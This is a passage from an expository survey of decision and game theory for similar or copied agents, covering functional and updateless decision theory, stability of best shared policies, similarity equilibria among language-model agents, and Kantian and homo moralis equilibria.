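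One commenter corrected the calculation by crediting each decider with only her share of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to her, and "nay" is worth $140. This gives the right ranking because the deciders' shares always add up to the whole donation. But equal shares of credit can mislead someone who takes the others' acts as given, as in Regan's example of the hundred people.

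If she does take them as given, what she should say depends on what she expects them to say. Suppose any other deciders will all say the same thing. She should then say "yea" only if she is more than about 45% confident that they will say it too. Saying "yea" is thus also a stable policy, but it fails the collective success test, much like going to the Low party in Hi-Lo. Saying "nay" passes all three tests, and a decider who updates on her evidence has a good reason to say it if she expects the others to.

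Armstrong (2011) extends this sort of reasoning to agents who are not identical. His anthropic decision theory relies on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs that one agent's decision is connected with the others', which come true when the agents hold them. He argues only that agents can gain by following this theory, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

### A guard and an inmate

The FDT formula above has the same weakness as UDT 1.0, because it chooses a response to one observation at a time. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Someone copies a deterministic agent, and chance makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role but can't communicate with the other. The inmate's payoff comes first in the table.

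| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Suppose the agent finds she is the guard. Under the formula, she sets the variable FDT(P, G, guard). The inmate has observed something different, so its choice is another variable, FDT(P, G, inmate). The same function can return different acts for the two roles, so neither variable depends on the other. The guard therefore takes the inmate's choice as fixed. Defecting earns her 2 points more if the inmate cooperates and 4 points more if it defects. The inmate's calculation has the same result, so both defect.

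Adding a deeper computation that both outputs depend on to the graph does not help, because the "do" operator cuts the links leading into the variable it sets. Changing the guard's output therefore changes neither the deeper computation nor the inmate's choice.

A policy specifies an act for each role. Before learning her role, the agent can compare four policies, knowing that her copy will follow the same one and that she is equally likely to be either player.

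| Policy | Payoff as inmate | Payoff as guard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The post at first concluded that UDT was the better theory. Its author added a correction after a reader pointed to a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. They used the simpler formula because it is easier to explain and the difference does not affect the cases in their paper. In the preferred version, the agent finds the policy π that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = π)] and then performs π(x), the act that π prescribes for her observation x. She cooperates in both roles, so the dilemma is a problem only for the simpler formula.

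Cooperating in both roles passes the tests of consistency and collective success, but it is not stable, because either player could gain 2 points by defecting alone.

### When a decision theory endorses itself

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory "to endorse its own use". A theory endorses its own use if an agent who follows it would, given the choice, keep using it to make her later decisions.

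CDT can recommend that an agent stop following it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent who knows that someone is about to copy her and have her play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If she can rewrite her decision procedure before the copying, CDT recommends making herself a cooperator, because the copy will then be a cooperator too and she will get 2 instead of 1. If her first chance comes after the copying, her aims are the same, but CDT recommends no change because she can no longer affect what the copy does.

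Rewriting herself early would not make her a follower of UDT either, because her new procedure would take account of copies made after the rewriting but treat earlier ones as beyond her influence. Anyone who already had her original code could use it to predict and exploit her.

Someone who follows the act-level version of FDT would also sometimes want to bind herself to act against it. If she foresees the guard and inmate dilemma, she would want to become a person who cooperates in both roles. A player in Psy-Kosh's problem who expects to fall for the argument for "yea" would want to bind herself beforehand to say "nay". Choosing a policy from the prior removes this motive, because the policies she compares already include anything she would bind herself to do. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who selects policies can always act as if she had updated on her observations, while an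 agent who updates cannot always follow the best policy.

Self-endorsement differs from stability. When the guard considers giving up her policy of cooperating, she supposes that the inmate would give it up as well, so she keeps it. In the stability test, only she changes her policy. Self-endorsement also does not guarantee a good result against agents with other aims, since two followers of UDT might both commit to daring in Chicken.

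Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim only for "fair" problems, in which an agent's results depend on how she behaves and not on which theory she follows. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The rules refer only to acts, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. Fiona is in effect in the position of the robots without labels, and followers of any theory that prescribes a definite act would do just as badly against their own copies.

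Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who both defend CDT, do not accept the requirement. They hold that a rational agent's theory may recommend one thing in advance and another when the time comes.

### If the function had a different output

What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent whose function returns "cooperate" has to suppose something impossible in order to evaluate defecting. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has a good model of how to do this. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the same held here, supposing that the function returns "defect" would imply both that her copy defects and that it cooperates.

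Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of an account is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. That comparison is most helpful when the agent does not know what her function returns, but FDT is supposed to work even when she is nearly certain of the output.

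They also reply that CDT has a similar problem, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act and must imagine performing the others. But imagining a different act at a particular time does not obviously require imagining different mathematics, and philosophers understand the first kind of supposition much better than the second.

Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects in this problem. This may be false, but it is not impossible. Supposing this seems to be enough for exact copies, since a copy is the same kind of agent by definition.

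He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem may hold its answers to other problems fixed. UDT 1.0 had the same difficulty when copy 1 had to work out what her choosing A implied about copy 2. A policy-level theory avoids this difficulty for the agent's own responses by setting them all at once, but the agent still needs to know what else in the world would change.

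### When two agents run the same function

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign marks negative numbers in both countries, but the same function in different notation if people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which function a physical process computes until someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and so no fact about what FDT recommends.

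This worry is less serious for exact copies, because any interpretation we apply consistently to two physically identical processes will assign them the same function. For agents who are merely similar, a defender could say that notation does not matter as long as knowing one agent's output would help us work out the other's. But knowing whether someone smokes also helps us work out whether she has the lesion, and FDT is supposed to ignore that kind of correlation.

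MacAskill argues this point further using Newcomb's problem, the case that did most to motivate FDT. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. FDT recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor used a model of the agent's decision function. But if she relied only on whether the agent was Scottish or English, FDT would seem to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Many cases lie between these two, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the predictor works should change the right choice.

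In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) accept that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a measure of similarity between algorithms, and they leave both to future work.

### Good policies and rational acts

Even a complete version of FDT might be a theory of which policies are good to have, not of which acts are rational. MacAskill illustrates this with a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one costs $100, and the left one is free but contains a bomb, which you can see and which will burn you to death if you take that box. Long ago, a predictor simulated you and put the bomb there only because she predicted that you would take the right box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and nobody will ever predict you again.

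A policy of taking the left box almost always costs nothing, while a policy of taking the right one always costs $100. FDT therefore recommends the left box unless you value your life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong. He argues that if you are certain what each act will lead to, you should take the one with the better result.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who follow FDT hardly ever end up in cases like this. They ask whether you would hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from your own daughter because she would do better without it. Schwarz answers that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Someone who already faces a blackmailer does better by paying a dollar than by being ruined. If we also count how often people face blackmailers, those known to refuse may do better. An engineer building an agent might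 well care about the second measure, but Schwarz does not think it makes refusing rational for someone already facing a demand. He grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

Schwarz also proposes building agents who cooperate because they follow CDT but care about each other. If the guard and the inmate each valued the other's payoff as much as their own, each would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. But caring about each other would not help Dai's two copies, whose interests already coincide and who only need a way to choose different options.

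The objection that a good policy can require irrational acts also does not apply to Dai's problem or to the deciders who say "nay", because in both cases each agent does best by following the policy if the others do. The guard and the inmate, however, would each gain by defecting alone. A critic will say that cooperating is therefore a good policy that requires irrational acts, while a defender of FDT will deny that either could defect alone when both are running the same computation.

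## Why the best shared policy is stable when agents want the same thing

The guard and the inmate could each gain by defecting alone because each has a separate payoff. Dai's two copies win or lose together, and neither can gain by abandoning their best shared policy. In every symmetric common-interest game, with any number of players, a policy that passes the collective success test also passes the stability test.

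If no combination of strategies would give the players more, then no single player can do better by switching. But the best shared policy is only the best of the combinations in which everyone does the same thing. If one player switches, the result is not one of those combinations and could be better, so the policy's stability needs a further argument.

### The proof

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that when all players want the same thing, none can improve on the best shared policy by switching alone. Suppose n players follow a shared policy worth V to each of them, and one player could raise this to V + g by switching to an act a while the others kept to the policy.

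1. Let every player instead do a with a small probability e, and otherwise follow the old policy. Each randomizes independently, so this is also a shared policy.
2. The probability that exactly one player makes the switch is ne(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, which is close to ne. The players then get V + g on average, whichever of them it was, because the game is symmetric.
3. The probability that two or more switch is at most n(n − 1)e²/2. The result may be terrible, but as e shrinks, e² shrinks much faster.
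4. If e is small enough, the new policy is therefore worth about neg more than the old one.
5. So the old policy was not the best shared policy.

The two robots at the charging bays illustrate the proof. If each goes left with probability 0.3, they reach different bays 42% of the time. If one robot went left for certain instead, this would rise to 70%, so g is 0.28. If each robot goes left for certain one time in ten and otherwise follows the old policy, it goes left with probability 0.37 overall, and they reach different bays 46.6% of the time. They can keep improving this way until each goes left half the time. Then they reach different bays half the time whatever either robot does alone, so g is zero.

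The proof uses only small changes to the shared policy, so a policy that is merely better than all similar shared policies is also a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by switching alone, even to a very different policy. Emmons and colleagues point out a consequence for machine learning, where developers often train one policy for a whole team by making small adjustments. Once no small shared adjustment improves the policy, retraining one agent alone can't help, and any improvement requires changing at least two. The result also holds approximately if the players' interests differ slightly. If each player's payoff is within ε of the common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by switching alone.

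The same issue arises in the study of voting. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a group that votes is more likely to be right than any one member. Most proofs assume that people vote sincerely, meaning for whichever option their own evidence favors. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that sincere voting by everyone can be irrational even if all voters want the same thing.

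For example, suppose that three jurors convict only if all of them vote guilty. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each juror has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. A juror's vote matters only if the other two vote guilty. If they vote sincerely, as their own evidence points, their evidence together outweighs hers, so she should vote guilty even when her evidence points to innocence. Sincere voting is therefore unstable. It is also not the best shared policy. It gives the right verdict 65.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% if every juror votes guilty on about 31% of the occasions when her evidence points to innocence. No juror can improve on that second policy by changing her own voting alone. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, concluded more generally that whenever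 sincere voting has the benefits that the jury theorem promises, some equilibrium has them too.

### Where the proof breaks down

When everyone shifts slightly towards some act, a player's payoff changes because of her own shift and the others' shifts. In a symmetric common-interest game, another player's shift affects her exactly as her own does, so n shifts change her payoff n times as much as one. If the players have separate payoffs, her own shift may help her while the others' shifts hurt her. The table shows the effects on one player when both players in a two-player game do a new act with a small probability e, ignoring terms in e².

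| Old policy and new act | From her own shift | From the other's shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots: left with probability 0.3, shifting to left | +0.28e | +0.28e | +0.56e |
| Prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, shifting to defect | +e | −2e | −e |
| Chicken: always yield, shifting to dare | +e | −2e | −e |
| Chicken: toss a coin, shifting to yield | 0 | +1.5e | +1.5e |

Always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and always yielding in Chicken can therefore be the best shared policies without being stable. The coin toss in Chicken is stable, because neither driver can gain by changing alone, but it isn't the best shared policy, since both would gain if they both yielded more often.

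### Roles and labels

The theorem applies to policies that give different instructions for different roles, as long as every player has the same chance of each role. Emmons and colleagues imagine two robots on one team that reach a resource only one of them can use. Each robot knows its own need, which is equally likely to be high or low. The resource is worth 6 to the team if it goes to a robot with high need and 4 if it goes to a robot with low need. An aggressive robot takes the resource from a cautious one. If both are cautious, one of them gets it at random, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it.

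The best shared policy is to be cautious when one's need is low and aggressive one time in six when it is high. The team averages about 5.04 under this policy (Emmons and colleagues give 4.28, which seems to be an arithmetic error), and neither robot can raise that average by changing only its own policy. But if the robots had labels, robot 1 could be aggressive whenever its need was high while robot 2 was always cautious, and the team would average 5.25.

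Labels make a bigger difference at the charging bays, where they raise the value of the best shared policy from ½ to 1. Labels that only partly distinguish the players can be enough. In another of the paper's examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each with a group of guests beside it. Each butler holds either food or drink, and guests can reach their own butler and the two nearest ones. A group is worth 2 points if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if it can reach only drink, and 0 if it can't reach drink. Without labels, the butlers do best if each holds drink with probability 0.59, which averages 6.6 points in total. If each butler knows which diagonal it is on, those on one diagonal can hold food and those on the other drink, for the full 8 points.

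### Stable policies can be fragile or bad

Nash's condition covers only changes by one player at a time. If one of the robots at the charging bays starts going left 51% of the time, the other is no longer indifferent and should always go right, which would help the pair. But if both robots have drifted towards the left, and each notices the other's drift and responds, they will both go right and collide.

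Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a best shared policy is safe from small joint changes only if it does not randomize. They then generated random common-interest games with two to five players and two to five acts. In 36% to 60% of these games, depending on their size, the best shared policy they found did randomize, and so was vulnerable to such changes.

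Players sometimes do best without randomizing, even when the ideal outcome requires them to act differently. Suppose ten robots get a reward of 1 if they all choose act A, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses B and the other nine choose C. Without labels to tell them apart, they could achieve the better arrangement by randomizing at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose A, and no small change they made together would improve on that policy.

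The theorem also doesn't imply that a stable policy is a good one. Hi-Lo has three stable policies: always going to High, always going to Low, and going to High with probability 0.4. The third makes the two parties equally attractive to the other friend, but it is worth only 1.2, less than any other shared policy. A player who follows the best policy while the others follow one of the worse ones may do harm.

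### If everyone uses updateless decision theory

Slepnev had long told people that updateless decision theory (UDT) was unusable in real life, because it seemed to require an agent to know which other agents were running the same computation. His forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that an agent does not need this knowledge when all the players have the same aims. In that case, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives them all the highest expected utility they can get, so each player can just use it. His informal version of the rule is to follow the simplest equilibrium that is best for everyone, and to keep to it however one's beliefs change during the game.

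This covers Dai's two copies and Psy-Kosh's charity problem but not the prisoner's dilemma, an exclusion Slepnev considers an advantage. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma requires detailed proofs about the other player to guard against cheating, while players with the same aims have no reason to cheat. He concludes that decision theory can handle common-interest games, but that conflicts between players belong to game theory and may have no single best solution.

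The players can get the highest possible utility only if something distinguishes them, so UDT gives the unlabeled robots ½ instead of 1. One commenter on the post pointed out that agents who individually settle on an equilibrium may settle on a poor one. Another objected that the argument at most justifies assuming that the others use UDT, and does not make the assumption unnecessary. In Psy-Kosh's problem, for example, if the other deciders have all chosen "yea", a lone "nay" means that the charity gets nothing. Slepnev accepted the second commenter's wording, but said he kept changing his mind about the idea.

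They also disagreed about ties. Slepnev regards a tie-breaking rule as a technical assumption that every decision theory needs. That is fair for copies of one program, but two separately written programs may break ties differently.

The objection to assuming that others use UDT seems right. Slepnev's argument does show that the players need not be copies, and can be quite different people, if they want the same thing and can all identify the same best plan. But each still needs some reason to expect the others to follow that plan, much as Sugden's team reasoners need assurance that the others are reasoning as a team.

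### Not knowing which copy you are

A single person can also be a team if she has to make the same decision more than once and can't remember whether she has made it before. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein describe an absent-minded driver whose route has two exits that look the same. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he exits with probability x each time, his expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², so the best plan is to exit with probability one third.

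When he reaches an exit, he may wonder whether to change the plan. The plan always takes him to the first exit and takes him to the second two thirds of the time, so he might put the probability that he is at the first at 3/5. If he then chooses a new probability for both exits, he will prefer to exit two thirds of the time. If he instead chooses only what to do now, and assumes that he will follow the old plan at the other exit, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the same is true of every optimal plan. In effect, the driver at one exit and the driver at the other are two players with the same payoff.

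The result depends on how the driver assigns the probabilities. The rule that gives 3/5 is called generalized thirding, and it makes the probability of being in a position proportional to how often one expects to be there. On a rival rule, he takes the probability of each whole journey and divides it equally among the exits he would reach on that journey. This gives a probability of 2/3 for being at the first exit. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 4/3 and driving on has one of 5/3, so he would abandon the best plan.

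Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply the same idea to predictors and similar agents. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent. An agent looking at the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is real, taking only that box costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two are equally likely and follows causal decision theory (CDT), she therefore values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both.

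This works only if the simulation cares about the real agent's winnings. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma thinks she is equally likely to be her real self or a simulation that determines what the other player does. Cooperating loses her real self 1 point in the first case and gains her 2 in the second, so she should cooperate. But suppose instead that she might be the other prisoner, and that she cares about the payoff of whichever prisoner she is. Cooperating then loses her a point either way, so a causal reasoner will defect. The argument produces cooperation by giving all the instances of one agent a common aim, so it does not refute the earlier diagnosis of the prisoner's dilemma.

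Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to agents who are only similar. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, and has to decide twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven of her, counting herself and three simulations for each of Theodora's two decisions. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates.

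| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Average payoff, judged in advance | Would a causal reasoner keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

She would keep to the best policy, but she would also keep to the worst. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs about which instance she might be will keep to a policy if and only if the slope of the expected result at that policy is zero or negative in the direction of each single act. The worst policy passes this test because the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. Jessica Taylor had shown in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) that a condition of this kind is necessary for the best policy but not sufficient. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player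 Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adds that finding the best of the policies that pass can be computationally intractable. CDT can therefore explain why an agent would keep to the best policy, but not how she would choose it over the others.

The proof requires that the others' behavior change smoothly as the agent's policy changes, and that the instances randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues show that both conditions matter. If the others' behavior can jump, no reasonable beliefs about which instance the agent is will make CDT endorse the best policy in every problem. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of herself if there may be one, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

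### Adoption by choice and by decree

Someone with power over a whole population may not care whether each person would choose to comply. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get everybody to follow one decision theory, through education or regulation. He scores a theory d by

E(U(d)),

the average utility that people would have if all of them followed d.

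Sjölander proposes "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to take the act she expects to be best for her in particular. He contrasts this with CDT, which he defines as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, and a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If everyone followed CDT by this definition, they would all smoke and average 0.6. If everyone followed personal decision theory, only those who benefit would smoke, and the average would be 1.

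He assumes that each agent has correct beliefs about what her acts would bring her, and that a decision theory affects her utility only through the act she chooses. He then proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, because when everyone follows it, each agent already gets the most that any of her acts could give her.

But in most of the games discussed so far, a person's utility also depends on what others do, which a decree also changes. Sjölander assumes that agents act independently and leaves interactions between them to future work. If we applied his score to the prisoner's dilemma, a decree to cooperate would get 2 and personal decision theory only 1, since each player would correctly see that defecting was better for her.

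His own analysis of Newcomb's problem has a similar result. He allows that changing someone's decision theory might change what the predictor expects of her, for instance through her body language. Suppose the predictor is more likely to expect her to take both boxes if she follows CDT instead of evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT scores higher if the difference in probability is more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is a tenth of a percentage point. Above it, a policymaker should impose EDT, though every person facing the boxes would get $1,000 more by disobeying.

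A policy's high score therefore gives the policymaker a reason to decree it, but individuals may still have no reason to obey. At Arthur's bar, the authorities could raise everyone's average payoff by decreeing the best shared probability of attending. They would have to keep checking attendance, though, because anyone who ignored the decree and went every week would do even better.

In a common-interest game, the best decree needs no enforcement, because nobody can gain by breaking it while the others comply. Announcing it can still help people switch from a worse habit. If the two friends in Hi-Lo usually go to Low, neither has a reason to go to High alone. A public announcement that both should go to High gives each a reason to expect the other there.

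## How similar agents must be for the reasoning to hold

Announcing the best shared policy is not enough to make players follow it in a prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter's argument for following it works only for players who are certain to choose alike, and few agents are. Even two AI agents that run on the same language model may have different instructions, surrounding software or numerical precision. So it matters what happens when agents reason only somewhat alike.

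### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express likeness as a number b between 0 and 1. Suppose that all the players in a symmetric game follow a policy s, and one of them considers switching to another policy, s′. She assumes that each of the others would make the same switch with probability b and would otherwise keep to s. If no switch looks profitable on that assumption, s is a similarity equilibrium. For two players, the condition is

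u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) × u(s′, s) + b × u(s′, s′) for every s′,

where u(s′, s) is the payoff from playing s′ against s. When b is 0, the last term vanishes and the condition is Nash's, which is the stability test. When b is 1, s has to be at least as good as every other shared policy, which is the collective success test.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, two cooperators get 2 each. If one of them defects, she gets 1 if the other defects too, which has probability b, and 3 otherwise. She therefore expects 3 − 2b from defecting, which is no better than 2 if b is at least ½, and mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium. Two defectors get 1 each, and one who switches to cooperating expects 2b, so mutual defection is an equilibrium only if b is at most ½. The threshold is lower when mutual cooperation pays more. If it paid 10 and defecting against a cooperator paid 11, with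 the other payoffs unchanged, a b of 0.1 would be enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

In Hofstadter's game, which paid 5, 3, 1 and 0, universal cooperation is an equilibrium only if b is at least ⅔. Comparing only the two acts gives a lower threshold, ½ again, because a cooperator who switches to defection expects 5 − 4b, which is no better than 3 if b is at least ½. But she could also defect occasionally. If she defects with a small probability e, she gains about 2e from her own defections and loses about 3be from the other player's, since the two rarely defect at once. She therefore gains overall if b is below ⅔. When b is 0.6, for example, switching entirely to defection would lower her payoff from 3 to 2.6, but defecting one time in six would raise it to about 3.017. If b is between ¼ and ⅔, the players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b) in equilibrium, which is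 two thirds when b is ½.

The same calculation for the other two-player games gives these results.

| Game | Best shared policy | When it is an equilibrium | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 2, 1, 0) | Always cooperate | b ≥ ½ | Always defect, if b ≤ ½ |
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Always cooperate | b ≥ ⅔ | Always defect, if b ≤ ¼; a mixture in between |
| Hi-Lo | Always High | Every b | Always Low, if b ≤ ⅔ |
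| Chicken | Always yield | b ≥ ½ | A mixture, if b < ½ |
| Anti-coordination | Toss a coin | Every b | None |

Likeness doesn't help the two robots at the charging bays, which toss coins and collide half the time whatever the value of b. In Hi-Lo, it can give the two friends a reason to switch to High when both usually go to Low. Switching has an expected payoff of 3b, which is more than the 2 from staying with Low if b is above ⅔.

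The result for Chicken depends on the payoffs. In Kundu and colleagues' version, both drivers get 0 if they yield and −10 if they crash. If only one dares, she gets 1 and the other gets −1. A driver who dares with a small probability e gains e and loses only be, so universal yielding is an equilibrium only if b is exactly 1. The drivers dare 10% of the time when b is 0 and about 3% when b is ½.

### Larger groups

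If each of n − 1 other players copies a switch independently with probability b, they all copy it with probability bⁿ⁻¹. Kundu and colleagues use this to prove that a player in a similarity equilibrium gets at least

(her payoff under the best shared policy) − R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where R is the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. If b is 0.95, she may fall short of the best shared policy by 5% of R in a game for two, 62% in a game for twenty and 92% in a game for fifty.

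Those worst cases occur in some games. In Wolf's game, pushing the button pays $100, and refraining pays $1,000 but only if all twenty players refrain. If they all intend to push, a player who considers refraining expects 1,000b¹⁹ dollars from it, so universal pushing remains an equilibrium until b reaches about 0.886. At that value, the maximum shortfall under the formula is exactly $900, which is the difference between the $100 each player gets and the $1,000 each would get if everyone refrained.

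Agents need to be less alike when each person's contribution helps regardless of what the others do. Suppose n people can each put $1 into a fund that grows by half and is then divided equally among them. A contributor gets back 1.5/n dollars from her own contribution and the same amount from that of each person who copies her. For universal contribution to be an equilibrium, the probability b that each other person copies her choice must be at least ⅓ with two people and ½ with three. The threshold rises with group size but stays below ⅔.

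The formula also assumes that the others copy a switch independently of one another. If the other nineteen players in Wolf's game were exact copies of each other, they would all switch or all stay, so the chance that they would all copy a switch would be b instead of b¹⁹.

### When no policy is an equilibrium

Finite symmetric games always have a similarity equilibrium when b is 0 or 1, but they may have none when b is in between. In one of Kundu and colleagues' examples, two sellers each name a price of $2, $3, $4 or $5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2.

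If both sellers name $5, undercutting to $4 is worth 4b + 6(1 − b), which is more than 5 when b is below 0.5. If both name $2, raising the price to $5 is worth 5b, which is more than 2 when b is above 0.4. When b is between 0.4 and 0.5, sellers who both name $3 or $4 would also want to change their price, and randomizing doesn't help, so each seller has a reason to change whatever policy they share.

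Some other games have no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. One example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2, a loss −2, and a tie 1 to each player. If both players always choose rock, each gets 1, but switching to paper is worth 2 − b, which is more. If both randomize evenly, each averages ⅓, but a player expects more from always choosing rock, because the other may do the same and produce a tie, which is worth 1. Every symmetric game with two players and two acts has at least one similarity equilibrium.

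### Would I want everyone to change as I do?

The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium does not require a numerical measure of how similar the agents are. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium of a symmetric game as everyone choosing the strategy that each player would most like everyone to choose. If players may randomize, this is the best shared policy, so the robots toss coins.

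Roemer also proposed a version for people who differ. A set of contributions is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if nobody would prefer everyone to change their contributions by the same factor. Suppose Ada and Ben are clearing a shared path, and each gets a benefit equal to their combined hours. Ada's effort reduces her payoff by half the square of her hours, and Ben's reduces his by twice the square of his. The table compares the multiplicative test with one based on whether either would want both to add the same amount of time.

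| Rule | Ada's hours | Ben's hours | Ada's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for him or her alone (Nash) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Neither wants both to multiply their hours | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Neither wants both to add equal time | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Under both tests, agents consider what would happen if everyone changed in the same way, but "the same way" can mean by the same proportion (the multiplicative test) or by the same amount (the additive test). Ada prefers the multiplicative test, and the additive one leaves her worse off than selfishness would. If Ben and Ada had the same costs, they would each work two hours under either test.

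*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) argues that measuring the same actions on a different scale can change the outcome. In *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026), two people with the same tastes but different wealth pay for a public good, and they can have strictly opposed interests in how contributions are measured. Roemer has insisted that Kantian reasoning presupposes symmetry. If he is right, unequal people must agree on what counts as doing the same thing before they can use the method, and they may have to bargain over it.

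The multiplicative test also depends on where people start. If Ada and Ben do no work, they pass, because any multiple of zero is zero. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) therefore calls Kantian equilibrium "status quo dependent".

Selfish people can exploit Kantians. Suppose Ada's neighbor has the same costs as she does but cares only about himself, so he works one hour whatever she does. Under the multiplicative test, Ada works about 1.6 hours and her payoff is 1.31, but she could have had 1.5 by working one hour. According to *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), whether Kantians can compete with selfish people in a mixed population depends on the point from which the test measures contributions. If Ada multiplied only the hours beyond the first, she would work one hour beside the selfish neighbor. Two Kantians using this test could still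 work two hours each, but the test would also allow them to work only one hour each.

### Partly moral preferences

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider people who give Kant's question some weight but also care about their actual payoff. A person of the type they call *homo moralis* chooses her strategy x, given the other player's strategy y, to maximize

(1 − k) × u(x, y) + k × u(x, x).

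The last term is what she would get if the other player used her strategy too, and k is her degree of morality. A selfish person has a k of 0.

In two-player games, the condition for an equilibrium among such people is the condition for a similarity equilibrium with k in place of b. So the thresholds in the first table and the examples with no equilibrium apply to them too. But b is a belief about what the other player would do, while k is part of what a person wants, so someone with a high k may be sure that nobody will copy her. If her k is above ½, she will cooperate in the first prisoner's dilemma even when she knows the other player will defect.

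Such a person is not an altruist either. Friends playing Hi-Lo can be stuck at Low even if they care about each other's payoffs, but not if they have a k above ⅔.

Alger and Weibull's main result concerns which preferences would survive natural selection if people with higher payoffs left more descendants. Let r be the probability that someone with a rare new preference meets another person who has it. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, explains why a population whose k equals r can resist newcomers. If the residents play x and the rare newcomers play z, the newcomers average

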